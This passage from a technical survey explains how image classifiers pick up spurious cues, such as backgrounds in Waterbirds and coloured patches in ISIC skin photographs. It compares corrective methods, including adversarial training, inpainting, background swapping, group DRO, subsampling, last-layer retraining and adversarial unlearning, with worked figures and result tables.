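Heo and colleagues use the networks' input gradients to explain the result on half-image digits. The penalty weakened the response to both the digit and the colour. IBP kept the response to the digit strong, but left a median gradient of 6.7 on the coloured half, nearly 3,000 times as large as with the penalty. When the two methods are combined, the network has to use the digit to withstand large changes in the colour, and the penalty then reduces its remaining response to the colour.

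Results for different settings support this and show that both PGD and the gradient penalty have to be strong enough. With PGD alone, accuracy was 19.1% when κ was 0.1, hardly better than ordinary training. It peaked at 74.6% when κ was 2 and fell to 57.0% when κ was 5. With the gradient penalty added, accuracy was 58.5% when κ was 0.1 and 95.1% when κ was 1. When the penalty was almost zero, even a κ of 3 gave only 75.5%.

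Proposition 1 does not explain why they complement each other. In its linear model, random noise raises the average squared error by the noise variance times the sum of the squared cue weights. A gradient penalty adds the same term, so the two corrections are equivalent there and have the same weakness. The benefit must come from how deep networks differ from linear ones. The penalty may smooth the network's response to the masked pixels, which would make it easier for PGD to find the worst change and keep IBP's ranges narrow.

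The effect extends beyond input gradients. CDEP, which had failed on these digits by itself, reached 84.8% when combined with PGD. But adding a penalty on the attention map of a small vision transformer did not improve on PGD alone, which scored 64.6% on that network, compared with 63.1% for the combination.

### Replacing whole regions

PGD and IBP treat the masked region as a set of numbers and produce patterns that no photograph contains. A developer can instead replace the region with realistic content, which also changes all its pixels together.

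Nauta and colleagues did this for the coloured patches in the ISIC photographs. They took an inpainting network trained on pictures of faces and trained it further on skin images without patches. They cut random ellipses out of these images near the edges, where patches usually lie, and the network learned to fill them with skin. They then used the network to paint over every patch in the classifier's training images and retrained the classifier on the edited images.

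The masks had to cover the whole patch because an inpainting network fills a hole by continuing the colours around it. A few leftover blue pixels could lead it to restore a blue patch.

When inpainting removes the patches from all training images, the classifier cannot learn that a patch means "benign", but it also does not learn to ignore patches. This may be why Nauta and colleagues' retrained network still missed many more cancers after they pasted patches into the test images. Pasting patches into malignant training images as well as benign ones would teach the network that a patch can accompany either label.

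Swapping backgrounds varies the cue in this way. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) presents AutoBackSwap, a method that needs only a few hundred masks. For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours dividing each of 287 images into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and marking the squares that showed the bird. A small network trained on these images then found the bird in all the others.

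The program then cuts out each bird and fills the hole with an inpainting network to produce a complete background. During training, it rotates, resizes and shifts a random bird and pastes it onto a random background. Half of the backgrounds come from waterbird images and half from landbird images, regardless of which kind of bird is pasted on, so the background no longer helps to identify the bird.

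The original data does not have to contain any of the missing combinations, because the program creates them. Roder and Schweighofer tested this by deleting the 240 training images in which the bird and background do not match.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | All training images | Without the 240 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training with generic image mixing | 74.3% | 15.9% |
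| Method of Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

The generic augmentation blends images or pastes rectangles from one into another, and varies the colours, regardless of where the bird is. It did nothing to correct the network, so random editing does not explain AutoBackSwap's benefit. The 2021 method also replaces foregrounds and backgrounds, but it requires a detailed mask for every training image and adds two loss terms. With a vision transformer as the classifier, AutoBackSwap still reached 89.8% without the exceptions, compared with 21.4% for ordinary training.

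Waterbirds favours a method that pastes birds onto backgrounds, because its test images were made in the same way. A fairer test is Spawrious, a set of images of four dog breeds in six settings, generated with a text-to-image model. In six versions of this test, AutoBackSwap changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.2 and +38.0 points compared with ordinary training. The smallest change was in the easiest one-to-one version, where the ordinary network already reached 89.1%. In the hardest many-to-many version, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%.

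The quality of the masks mattered more than the quality of the new backgrounds. Filling the hole with the background's average colour instead of using the inpainting network lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Accuracy fell sharply when the masks for training the detector left out squares that the bird only partly covered, but it barely fell when they included too much background.

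Ghitu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with masks that mark the cue instead of the object. Enlarging these masks so that they covered part of the object was the most harmful error, while shrinking them had little effect. In both experiments, treating part of the object as irrelevant did more harm than leaving some of the cue in place. A developer who is unsure where the boundary lies should therefore treat the uncertain area as part of the object.

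### Traces left by editing

An edit can introduce a new spurious cue. In the ISIC collection, only benign photographs have patches to paint over, so every inpainted photograph is benign. If inpainting leaves a faint blur, the blur predicts the label as reliably as the patch did, and a network may learn to use it.

Nauta and colleagues checked whether a classifier reacts to inpainting by filling random regions of patch-free photographs. If that classifier was trained on unedited photographs, the result is weak evidence about how one trained on edited photographs would behave. It would be safer to fill random regions in malignant training images too, so that traces of inpainting occur with both labels.

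Image generators also readily exploit such traces. *PCaPaint* (2026) examines the use of diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in steps, to paint tumours into scans of healthy tissue. These models receive the healthy scan with the area meant for the tumour blanked out. When the blank had a constant value, one existing model learned to reconstruct the healthy tissue instead of painting a tumour. When the blank was filled with random noise, training penalised this shortcut, and the model painted better tumours.

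AutoBackSwap avoids the problem of one-sided editing by treating all classes alike, so a pasted edge does not predict the label. But a cut-out bird can include a rim of its old background, and if most waterbirds kept a rim of water, the correlation would remain. If part of the bird is instead left in the background, the inpainting network may paint a bird back in. Roder and Schweighofer therefore use two masks for each image. A strict mask selects the bird with as little background as possible, and a generous mask removes every square that might contain part of the bird.

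### Cues that overlap the object

All these methods assume that the cue and the core feature occupy different pixels. Roder and Schweighofer state that their method does not address cues that are part of the object. Dembinsky and colleagues observed this limit when they trained on the object alone. This helped less, and less consistently, against a colour cast than against a coloured square or a background that strongly predicted the label.

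Skin photographs contain cues of both kinds. *CAMEO* (2026) names the tone of the surrounding skin and the dark edges that some instruments produce, and proposes editing the skin around a lesion while leaving the lesion untouched. This method suits dark edges, but skin tone is harder to handle because it can also affect the lesion's colour.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) reports further correlations in the 2019 ISIC images. Redness correlates with harmless moles (0.22), and reflections correlate with benign keratosis, a harmless growth (0.16). Both can appear on the lesion itself. In those images, replacing the surroundings would not remove them, and masking them would hide part of the lesion.

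For such cues, a developer can vary a property of the whole image instead of a region, for example by randomly shifting the colours of every photograph. This breaks the link between a colour cast and the label, but also discards any medical information in the colour. The loss may be small, since switching to greyscale lowered the AUC of Bolelli and colleagues' network by only about 0.01. However, their test images came from the same archive as the training images, so part of the small advantage of colour may have come from spurious cues.

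## Giving more weight to images that break the correlation

Even without masks, a developer may know which training images contradict the cue. In Waterbirds, these are the 240 exceptions, which make up only 5% of the training images. An obvious correction is to give them more weight during training.

### How reweighting changes the loss

Reweighting divides each image's loss by p_g, the share of the training set that belongs to its group:

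minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) / p_g(i)

Here g(i) is the group of image i. The table shows the effect of the weighting on Waterbirds, assuming that every image has the same loss and the weights are scaled to average 1.

| Group | Images | Share of ordinary loss | Weight per image | Share of reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 | 25% |
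| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 | 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 | 25% |

One waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background still misclassifies 5% of the training images, but its weighted error is 50%, no better than guessing.

### Group DRO

Reweighting sets the weights by group size, but a small group is not always a difficult one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets them by loss instead. Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds to test this method, which minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

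minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight q_g for every group, and the weights always add up to 1. Each step draws an image from some group g, calculates its loss ℓ, and makes three updates:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ)

q ← q / (sum of all the weights)

θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ

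The constants η_q and η_θ are step sizes. Suppose η_q is 0.1, all four weights start at 0.25, and the loss is 3.0 for waterbirds on land, 1.5 for landbirds on water, 0.2 for waterbirds on water, and 0.1 for landbirds on land. After one draw from each group, the weight of the waterbirds on land is 0.30. After ten draws from each, with the same losses, it is 0.75, while the weight of the landbirds on land has dropped to 0.04. Once the network improves on waterbirds on land, their loss falls and the weight shifts to other groups.

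The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that if the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem, and they may not exist for a neural network. In one example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

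In practice, reweighting and group DRO differed only modestly on images. With carefully chosen settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On a collection of sentence pairs, however, reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

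### Why the weights stop mattering

These results depend on keeping the network from fitting its training images perfectly. Once it classifies every training image correctly and confidently, the loss is close to zero for every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve.

Reweighting fades for the same reason. When an image has a large margin m, its cross-entropy loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying this by a weight w gives

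w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight of 62 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 62, or 4.1. That is a lot at the beginning of training, when margins are near zero. But margins keep growing while the 4.1 stays fixed, so it matters less and less. For a linear model that can fit all the images, Sagawa and colleagues point out in their work on model size that training leads to the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights.

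With strong weight decay or early stopping, the network cannot fit every training image, and the objective determines which errors it makes. The table shows the accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' networks on the Waterbirds test images.

| | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, full training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
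| Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Strong weight decay, adjusted for group size | Does not apply | Does not apply | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Strong weight decay here means 10,000 times the usual amount. Used alone, it makes the problem worse, because ordinary training loses accuracy on the rare images first. With this much weight decay, the ordinary network correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for a network trained with group DRO.

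Sagawa and colleagues write that without strong regularisation, group DRO performs much like ordinary training. That is true on CelebA, where both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, but on Waterbirds group DRO was already 17 points ahead.

Even with strong weight decay, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To reduce this gap, Sagawa and colleagues made the adjustment in the last row, adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, the value that worked best on validation images, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to push the small group's loss lower. With C = 4, the adjustment was too strong and the large groups did worse.

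### Discarding most of the images

Instead of counting the rare images more heavily, a developer can discard images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. In this smaller set the background no longer predicts the label, and the method doesn't rely on image weights, whose effect can fade during training.

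Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks did better on the worst group with subsampling, but not with reweighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, which was small. Both had an average error of about 11%. After subsampling, half of the images break the correlation, so relying on the cue no longer reduces how much the network has to memorise.

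*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for max-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. These classifiers depend on the most extreme examples, and a large group has more of them than a small one.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods under equal conditions in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, with five training runs per combination. The times are medians over two image collections and two text collections.

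| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 79.7% | 39 |
| Classes reweighted | 86.1% | 82.9% | 39 |
| Classes subsampled | 82.4% | 79.9% | 19 |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6% | 84.3% | 33 |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 39 |

Group subsampling matched group DRO on images in about an eighth of the time. It also depended least on regularisation. With only weak weight decay and no early stopping, its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average across the four collections, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting.

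Balancing only the classes does little to break the correlation in Waterbirds, because the background still matches the bird in 95% of the images of each class. Subsampling to balance the classes also reduces the number of images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

Subsampling has a drawback when the cue is mild. On the sentence pairs, where the misleading words occur in only a small part of the data, group DRO reached 78.0% and group subsampling 68.9%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding so many examples did more harm than the cue did. The image networks had also already learned general features from ImageNet, which probably helps explain why 224 bird pictures were enough.

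### The validation images

The most surprising figure in the comparison is ordinary training's 85.5% on Waterbirds, since Sagawa and colleagues had measured 60.0% and 63.7%. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels for those images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four collections fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and by 10.4 to 24.4 points for the other methods. Using group labels in training as well gained at most 7 points over ordinary training.

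Waterbirds makes this kind of selection unusually easy because its validation images, like its test images, have balanced backgrounds. If the validation images had the same proportions as the training set, only about 14 would show a waterbird on land, and a single error would change that group's accuracy by 7 points.

Labels for the training images can be less exact. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

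### Guessing the rare images from early errors

Some methods don't need group labels for the training images because they use the order in which a network learns. If the network learns the cue first, the images it misclassifies early in training should mostly be ones that contradict the cue.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a procedure with two stages. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way for T passes and collects the training images it misclassifies in an error set E. A second network then trains on all the images, but sees those in E λ times as often:

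minimise over θ: λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The choice of T matters because a network that trains too long fits every image and leaves E empty. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped their Waterbirds network after one pass, it misclassified 93% of the training images in its worst group, so most of that group would end up in E. But E also includes mislabelled images and birds that are hard to recognise on any background, and the method cannot distinguish these from the exceptions.

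Learning from Failure, a method that Nam and colleagues published in 2020, trains two networks side by side. According to Liu and colleagues, the first network is deliberately biased by the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.95 and one with p = 0.01 a factor of 0.1, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each image by

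W = ℓ_biased / (ℓ_biased + ℓ_second),

where both losses are cross-entropy. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a landbird on land and 0.05 for a waterbird on land, and the second network gives 0.6 and 0.5. The weights are then 0.02 and 0.81, so the waterbird counts about 40 times as much.

Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice did better than Learning from Failure. Averaged over four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

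The later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues found almost no advantage for Just Train Twice over ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds, against 85.5% for ordinary training, and 75.6% on CelebA, against 79.7%. It also took nearly twice as long. Ordinary training apparently did as well because of the thorough search for settings. Just Train Twice needs the same search to choose T and λ, and its average worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points when the validation images had no group labels.

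### Selecting images by what is hard to learn

Data pruning selects a small part of a dataset that should train a network nearly as well as the whole. Images are usually scored by difficulty, for instance by their loss early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* shows why this fails when there is a spurious cue. If the network learns the cue faster than the core feature, the expected early loss is below log 2 for every image in which the cue is right and above log 2 for every image in which it is wrong, where log 2 is the loss of an undecided guess between two classes. In bird photos where the background is the cue, the score then reflects the background and reveals little about the bird. Keeping only easy images would discard birds on unusual backgrounds, while keeping only hard ones would miss unusual birds on their normal background.

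The proposed method scores the cue and the core feature separately, without group labels. A first network learns mainly the cue. After every pass, each image is weighted by exp(−loss/median loss), so an image with no loss gets a weight of 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets less than 0.01.

The developer then freezes this network and trains a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's class scores. If the first network is 99% sure that a bird on land is a landbird, but it is actually a waterbird, the second network's own scores must favour waterbird by more than 4.6 for the combined prediction to be right. Where the first network is correct, the second has little to add. The developer sums each network's loss on an image over the whole of training to get the two difficulty scores for that image.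 These scores stand in for a measurement of how far a network has to memorise the image, which would take more computation.

Ordinary training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images, gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than training on all the images. This fits the success of subsampling, and shows that part of the benefit doesn't require labelling the background of every training image. The method still assumes that the network learns the cue before the core feature. If the core feature were easier to learn, the two scores would be swapped.

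### The empty group in the ISIC images

All these methods need some images that contradict the cue, but the ISIC collection has no malignant lesion with a patch. The reweighting formula would divide by zero for this group, and group DRO can take its maximum only over the three groups that exist.

Balancing those three groups can even strengthen the correlation. In the original collection, 19.5% of the images without a patch are malignant, and none of the images with a patch are. If the three groups count equally, the malignant share rises to 50% among images without a patch and stays at zero among images with one.

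Heo and colleagues included group DRO in their comparison. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs. The worst group can differ between runs, so the worst-group average can be lower than the average for any single group.

| ISIC images, correctly classified | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 55.9% ± 2.3 | 72.4% ± 4.0 |
| Benign, with patch | 96.5% ± 2.4 | 63.2% ± 14.8 |
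| Malignant | 79.6% ± 6.6 | 64.1% ± 5.6 |
| Average | 77.3% ± 2.4 | 66.6% ± 5.4 |
| Worst group | 55.9% ± 2.3 | 58.5% ± 10.7 |

The worst group gained 2.6 points, which is much smaller than the variation between runs, and the average fell by almost 11 points. The three groups are now closer together mainly because the two easier ones got worse.

The drop on benign lesions with a patch probably occurs because group DRO gives less weight to groups with low loss. These images are easy, so their weight shrinks until the network begins to misclassify them. If the weight becomes very small, the effect is similar to leaving the patched images out of training, which would also weaken the link between patch and label. Heo and colleagues did not test this network on images with the patch removed, so it is unclear how much the network still relied on the patch.

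On the half-image digits, the problem is more extreme. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, and 90 of them are empty in the training images. Heo and colleagues grouped the images by digit alone, and report 64.1% accuracy for group DRO and 28.1% on the worst digit, compared with 15.1% and 10.5% for ordinary training. Such a large gain is hard to explain, because changing the weight of a digit does not make its colour a less reliable clue to the digit. The figures also match a gradient-penalty result in the appendix, so they may be a copying error. The result is therefore weak evidence that group DRO works without counterexamples.

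Other artefacts in skin photographs occur with several diagnoses, so reweighting can give more weight to the images that break the correlation. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, cites a 2022 evaluation in which classifiers recognised 70% of melanomas overall but only 53% of those with pen markings. Pen markings were more common in training images of two other conditions, actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma. Bissoto applied group DRO to groups defined by dark corners, hair, rulers and ink. The networks became more robust to these artefacts but not more robust in general, and their performance on images from other sources remained uncertain.

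### When more photographs help

If a group has no images, only new ones, real or edited, can fill it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces many spurious correlations to selection bias, which more photographs collected in the same way would repeat. Doubling Waterbirds would provide 112 waterbirds on land instead of 56, but also 6,996 landbirds on land, and the background would still predict the type of bird correctly 95% of the time.

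More images that break the correlation would help somewhat, because they show more kinds of bird on the wrong background. Adding only images that follow the correlation can do harm. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues with a fixed number of training examples, worst-group error rose with the share of examples in which the cue matched the label, in both small and large models. Similarly, in subsampling experiments, a network trained on 224 Waterbirds images did at least as well on its worst group as networks that also had the other 4,571. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the advice to "just collect more data".

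For the ISIC patches, waiting for counterexamples is impractical. Nauta and colleagues found no patches in 2,506 images of malignant lesions. If these images were a random sample, the true rate of patches would be below about 0.12% with 95% confidence, and finding even 56 malignant images with a patch would mean collecting at least 47,000 of them. More pictures from the school study would add only harmless moles.

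A clinic could deliberately collect images that break the correlation by putting the same stickers beside every lesion it photographs, before anyone knows the diagnosis. A laboratory could lay healthy and infected sugar-beet leaf discs on agar from the same batch. If the fungus changes the agar, the laboratory would also have to photograph healthy discs on agar that had previously held infected ones.

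## What stays in the network's features after correction

An image classifier's earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features. Its final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each class. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may lack a good feature for the bird, or it may have one but give the background more weight. In the second case, correcting the final layer should be enough.

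### Refitting only the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with last-layer retraining, which they call deep feature reweighting. They first trained a network normally on all the training images. Then they discarded the final layer, left the rest unchanged, and computed the features of a separate, smaller set of images with groups of equal size. They fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to these features. Because there were few images relative to the number of features, they added a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

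On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO scores about the same on both datasets but needs a group label for every training image, while last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the validation images, which it uses both to fit weights and to choose settings.

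Kirichenko and colleagues examined what the networks had learned before the correction by training them on different versions of Waterbirds and testing them on birds pasted onto a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
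| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without counterexample images recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ordinary training learns the core feature well and that the failure comes from the weights in the final layer.

They found an exception using images that join a simple digit to a harder picture, with networks that had not been pretrained. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their features on balanced images could still identify the harder picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was less accurate for photographs of cars and trucks, the pairing in which Shah and colleagues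 had seen networks ignore the photograph. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, the linear classifier worked for all three pairings.

Later work suggests that the balanced images are less essential than they seemed. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* found that retraining can work well when group labels are used only to choose settings. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that it can help even when the held-out images are an unbalanced part of the training set. The paper's experiments did not support its initial hypothesis that the held-out images counteract neural collapse, in which the features of each class bunch together late in training.

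### Where good features come from

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appears, because most of the network's ability to recognise the birds came from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer to balanced Waterbirds images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network had also trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network, pretrained on the version of ImageNet with some 21,000 categories, including many of the same bird species, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The researchers advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. Training on the target images improved the features more clearly for CelebA, satellite pictures and chest X-rays.

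The same procedure shows that group DRO's advantage over ordinary training on Waterbirds lay almost entirely in the final layer. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Strong weight decay behaved similarly. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards.

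Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. Across 78 networks trained on Waterbirds, those with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting.

The spurious cue also remains in the features. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict the background instead of the bird, and its accuracy was about 91% even in its worst group. Last-layer retraining gives such features less weight but does not delete them, so another classifier built on the same features can use the cue again.

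Some biases also lie in layers before the final one. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape disagree, choosing the shape in only 21.4% of such images. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the final layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%.

### The method applied to skin lesions

Le and colleagues repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on the ISIC photographs. In Waterbirds, landbirds were easier to classify on land than on water, but refitting reduced the gap from 13.1 points to 4.2. For waterbirds, which were easier to classify on water, the gap fell from 23.7 points to 2.5.

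The ISIC collection has no images of malignant lesions with a patch, so Le and colleagues made some by pasting patches into 60 validation and 479 test images. They refitted the final layer on 240 images, 60 from each group.

| ISIC images, correctly classified | Ordinary training | After refitting the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
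| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The network recognised many more cancers but raised about four times as many false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. A change in the decision threshold probably explains part of this. The training images contained more than seven benign lesions for each malignant one, while the 240 images contained equal numbers, so the new layer was less biased towards "benign".

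These accuracies are a poor measure of reliance on the patch. Pasting in a patch made no difference to the original network, whereas it made Nauta and colleagues' network miss most cancers, so the original network may have depended little on patches to begin with. After refitting, the network was most accurate on malignant lesions with a patch, possibly because every pasted patch in the 240 images lay beside a cancer. If pasting leaves visible edges, the new layer could have learned to treat them as a sign of malignancy, which would have raised its accuracy on the test images.

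Le and colleagues used maps of what the refitted network responded to and concluded that it still depended on the patch. In some images, it still responded to the patch, though less than to the lesion. They then examined individual features. Some responded only to the patch or the image border, and refitting had set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and refitting kept some of these.

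Refitting had set 96% of the weights to zero for ISIC and 65% for Waterbirds, so the result was not simply due to removing too few features. Le and colleagues caution that their maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not carry over to other datasets. Their caution about the maps is justified, since Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps can highlight a tag that a network ignores. The evidence for mixed features is suggestive, but changing the patch in the same photograph would have been a stronger test.

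### When one feature responds to both

A linear layer can sometimes separate a cue from the core feature even if every feature mixes them. Let c be the core signal and s the cue, and suppose the network has two features:

h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c + 0.5s

Suppose two features are h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c + 0.5s, where c is the signal from the object and s is the spurious cue. The next layer can cancel the cue by computing 2h₂ − h₁, which equals c. If the second feature is c + 0.9s instead, the layer needs 10h₂ − 9h₁. Independent random errors of equal size in the two features are then multiplied by about 13 in the result, compared with 2.2 in the first case. A penalty on the weights also discourages such large values. If both features mix c and s in the same proportion, no weights can separate them.

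The switching features that Le and colleagues describe are even harder to correct. When a patch is present, such a feature carries little information about the lesion, and changing its weight cannot restore that information.

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trace much of the mixing to global average pooling, a step near the end of many image networks. The last convolutional layer produces grids that record where in the image the network detected each pattern, and pooling then replaces each grid with its average. If a grid responds to the digit in one half of an image and to the photograph in the other, the average combines the two responses.

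Researchers replaced either the photograph or the digit in an image with one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph, the core feature in this task, accounted for 95.6% of the change in a network trained without the correlation, 69.9% after ordinary training, and 81.6% after refitting the final layer. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised the share only to 85.7%. However, individual locations in each grid mostly responded to either the photograph or the digit.

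Chew and Wang therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

h_j = Σ_p a_jp · A_jp

Here A_jp is the response of grid j at location p, and a_jp is a weight that a small attention module calculates for each image. The researchers trained only this module and the final layer, again on balanced images, and the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. The method suits these images because the cue and the core feature never overlap. It would be less effective if the cue were a colour cast or the scale of a lesion.

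### Training a network to forget the cue

A developer can try to erase a cue from the features instead of lowering its weight. Adversarial unlearning does this by adding a second classifier that is trained to predict the cue from the same features. The feature layers are trained to make this second classifier fail while keeping the main classifier accurate.

There are two common ways to make it fail. Gradient reversal multiplies the second classifier's gradient by a negative number before it reaches the feature layers, so a step that would have made the cue easier to predict makes it harder. A confusion loss rewards the feature layers when the second classifier gives every cue value the same probability. With M possible values and predicted probabilities p_m, it is

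−(1/M) Σ_m log p_m.

For a ruler that is either present or absent, this loss is 0.69 when the prediction is 50–50 and 2.31 when it is 99–1.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* tests both of them on skin markings and rulers. The researchers strengthened each artefact's correlation with malignancy in the ISIC training images by removing images of benign lesions that had the artefact and duplicating images of malignant lesions that had it. The test images showed the same 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant, with and without the artefact. The markings came from real photographs, while the researchers added the rulers digitally. The table gives the AUC, averaged over six runs.

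| Training | No markings | Markings | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every version reduced the harm, but even with the best method for each artefact, the AUC was 0.03 to 0.04 lower when the artefact was present. The method also requires a cue label for every training image. The researchers produced these labels partly by colour and partly by hand.

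Erasing traces of the camera gave less consistent results. The researchers used image size as a stand-in for the camera and tested on photographs from other sources. On one set of ordinary clinical photographs, the confusion loss raised the AUC of a ResNeXt-101 network from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered that of a ResNet-101 from 0.704 to 0.617. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues had tried to make networks unlearn seven skin-image artefacts at once and concluded that the technique was not ready for the task.

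### What is lost with the cue

Unlearning a cue is inherently difficult when the cue is correlated with the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the images. A perfect bird classifier predicts "waterbird" for 95% of the water images and 5% of the land images, so its predictions carry information about the background. If the features contained no trace of the background, the classifier would have to predict "waterbird" equally often on water and on land.

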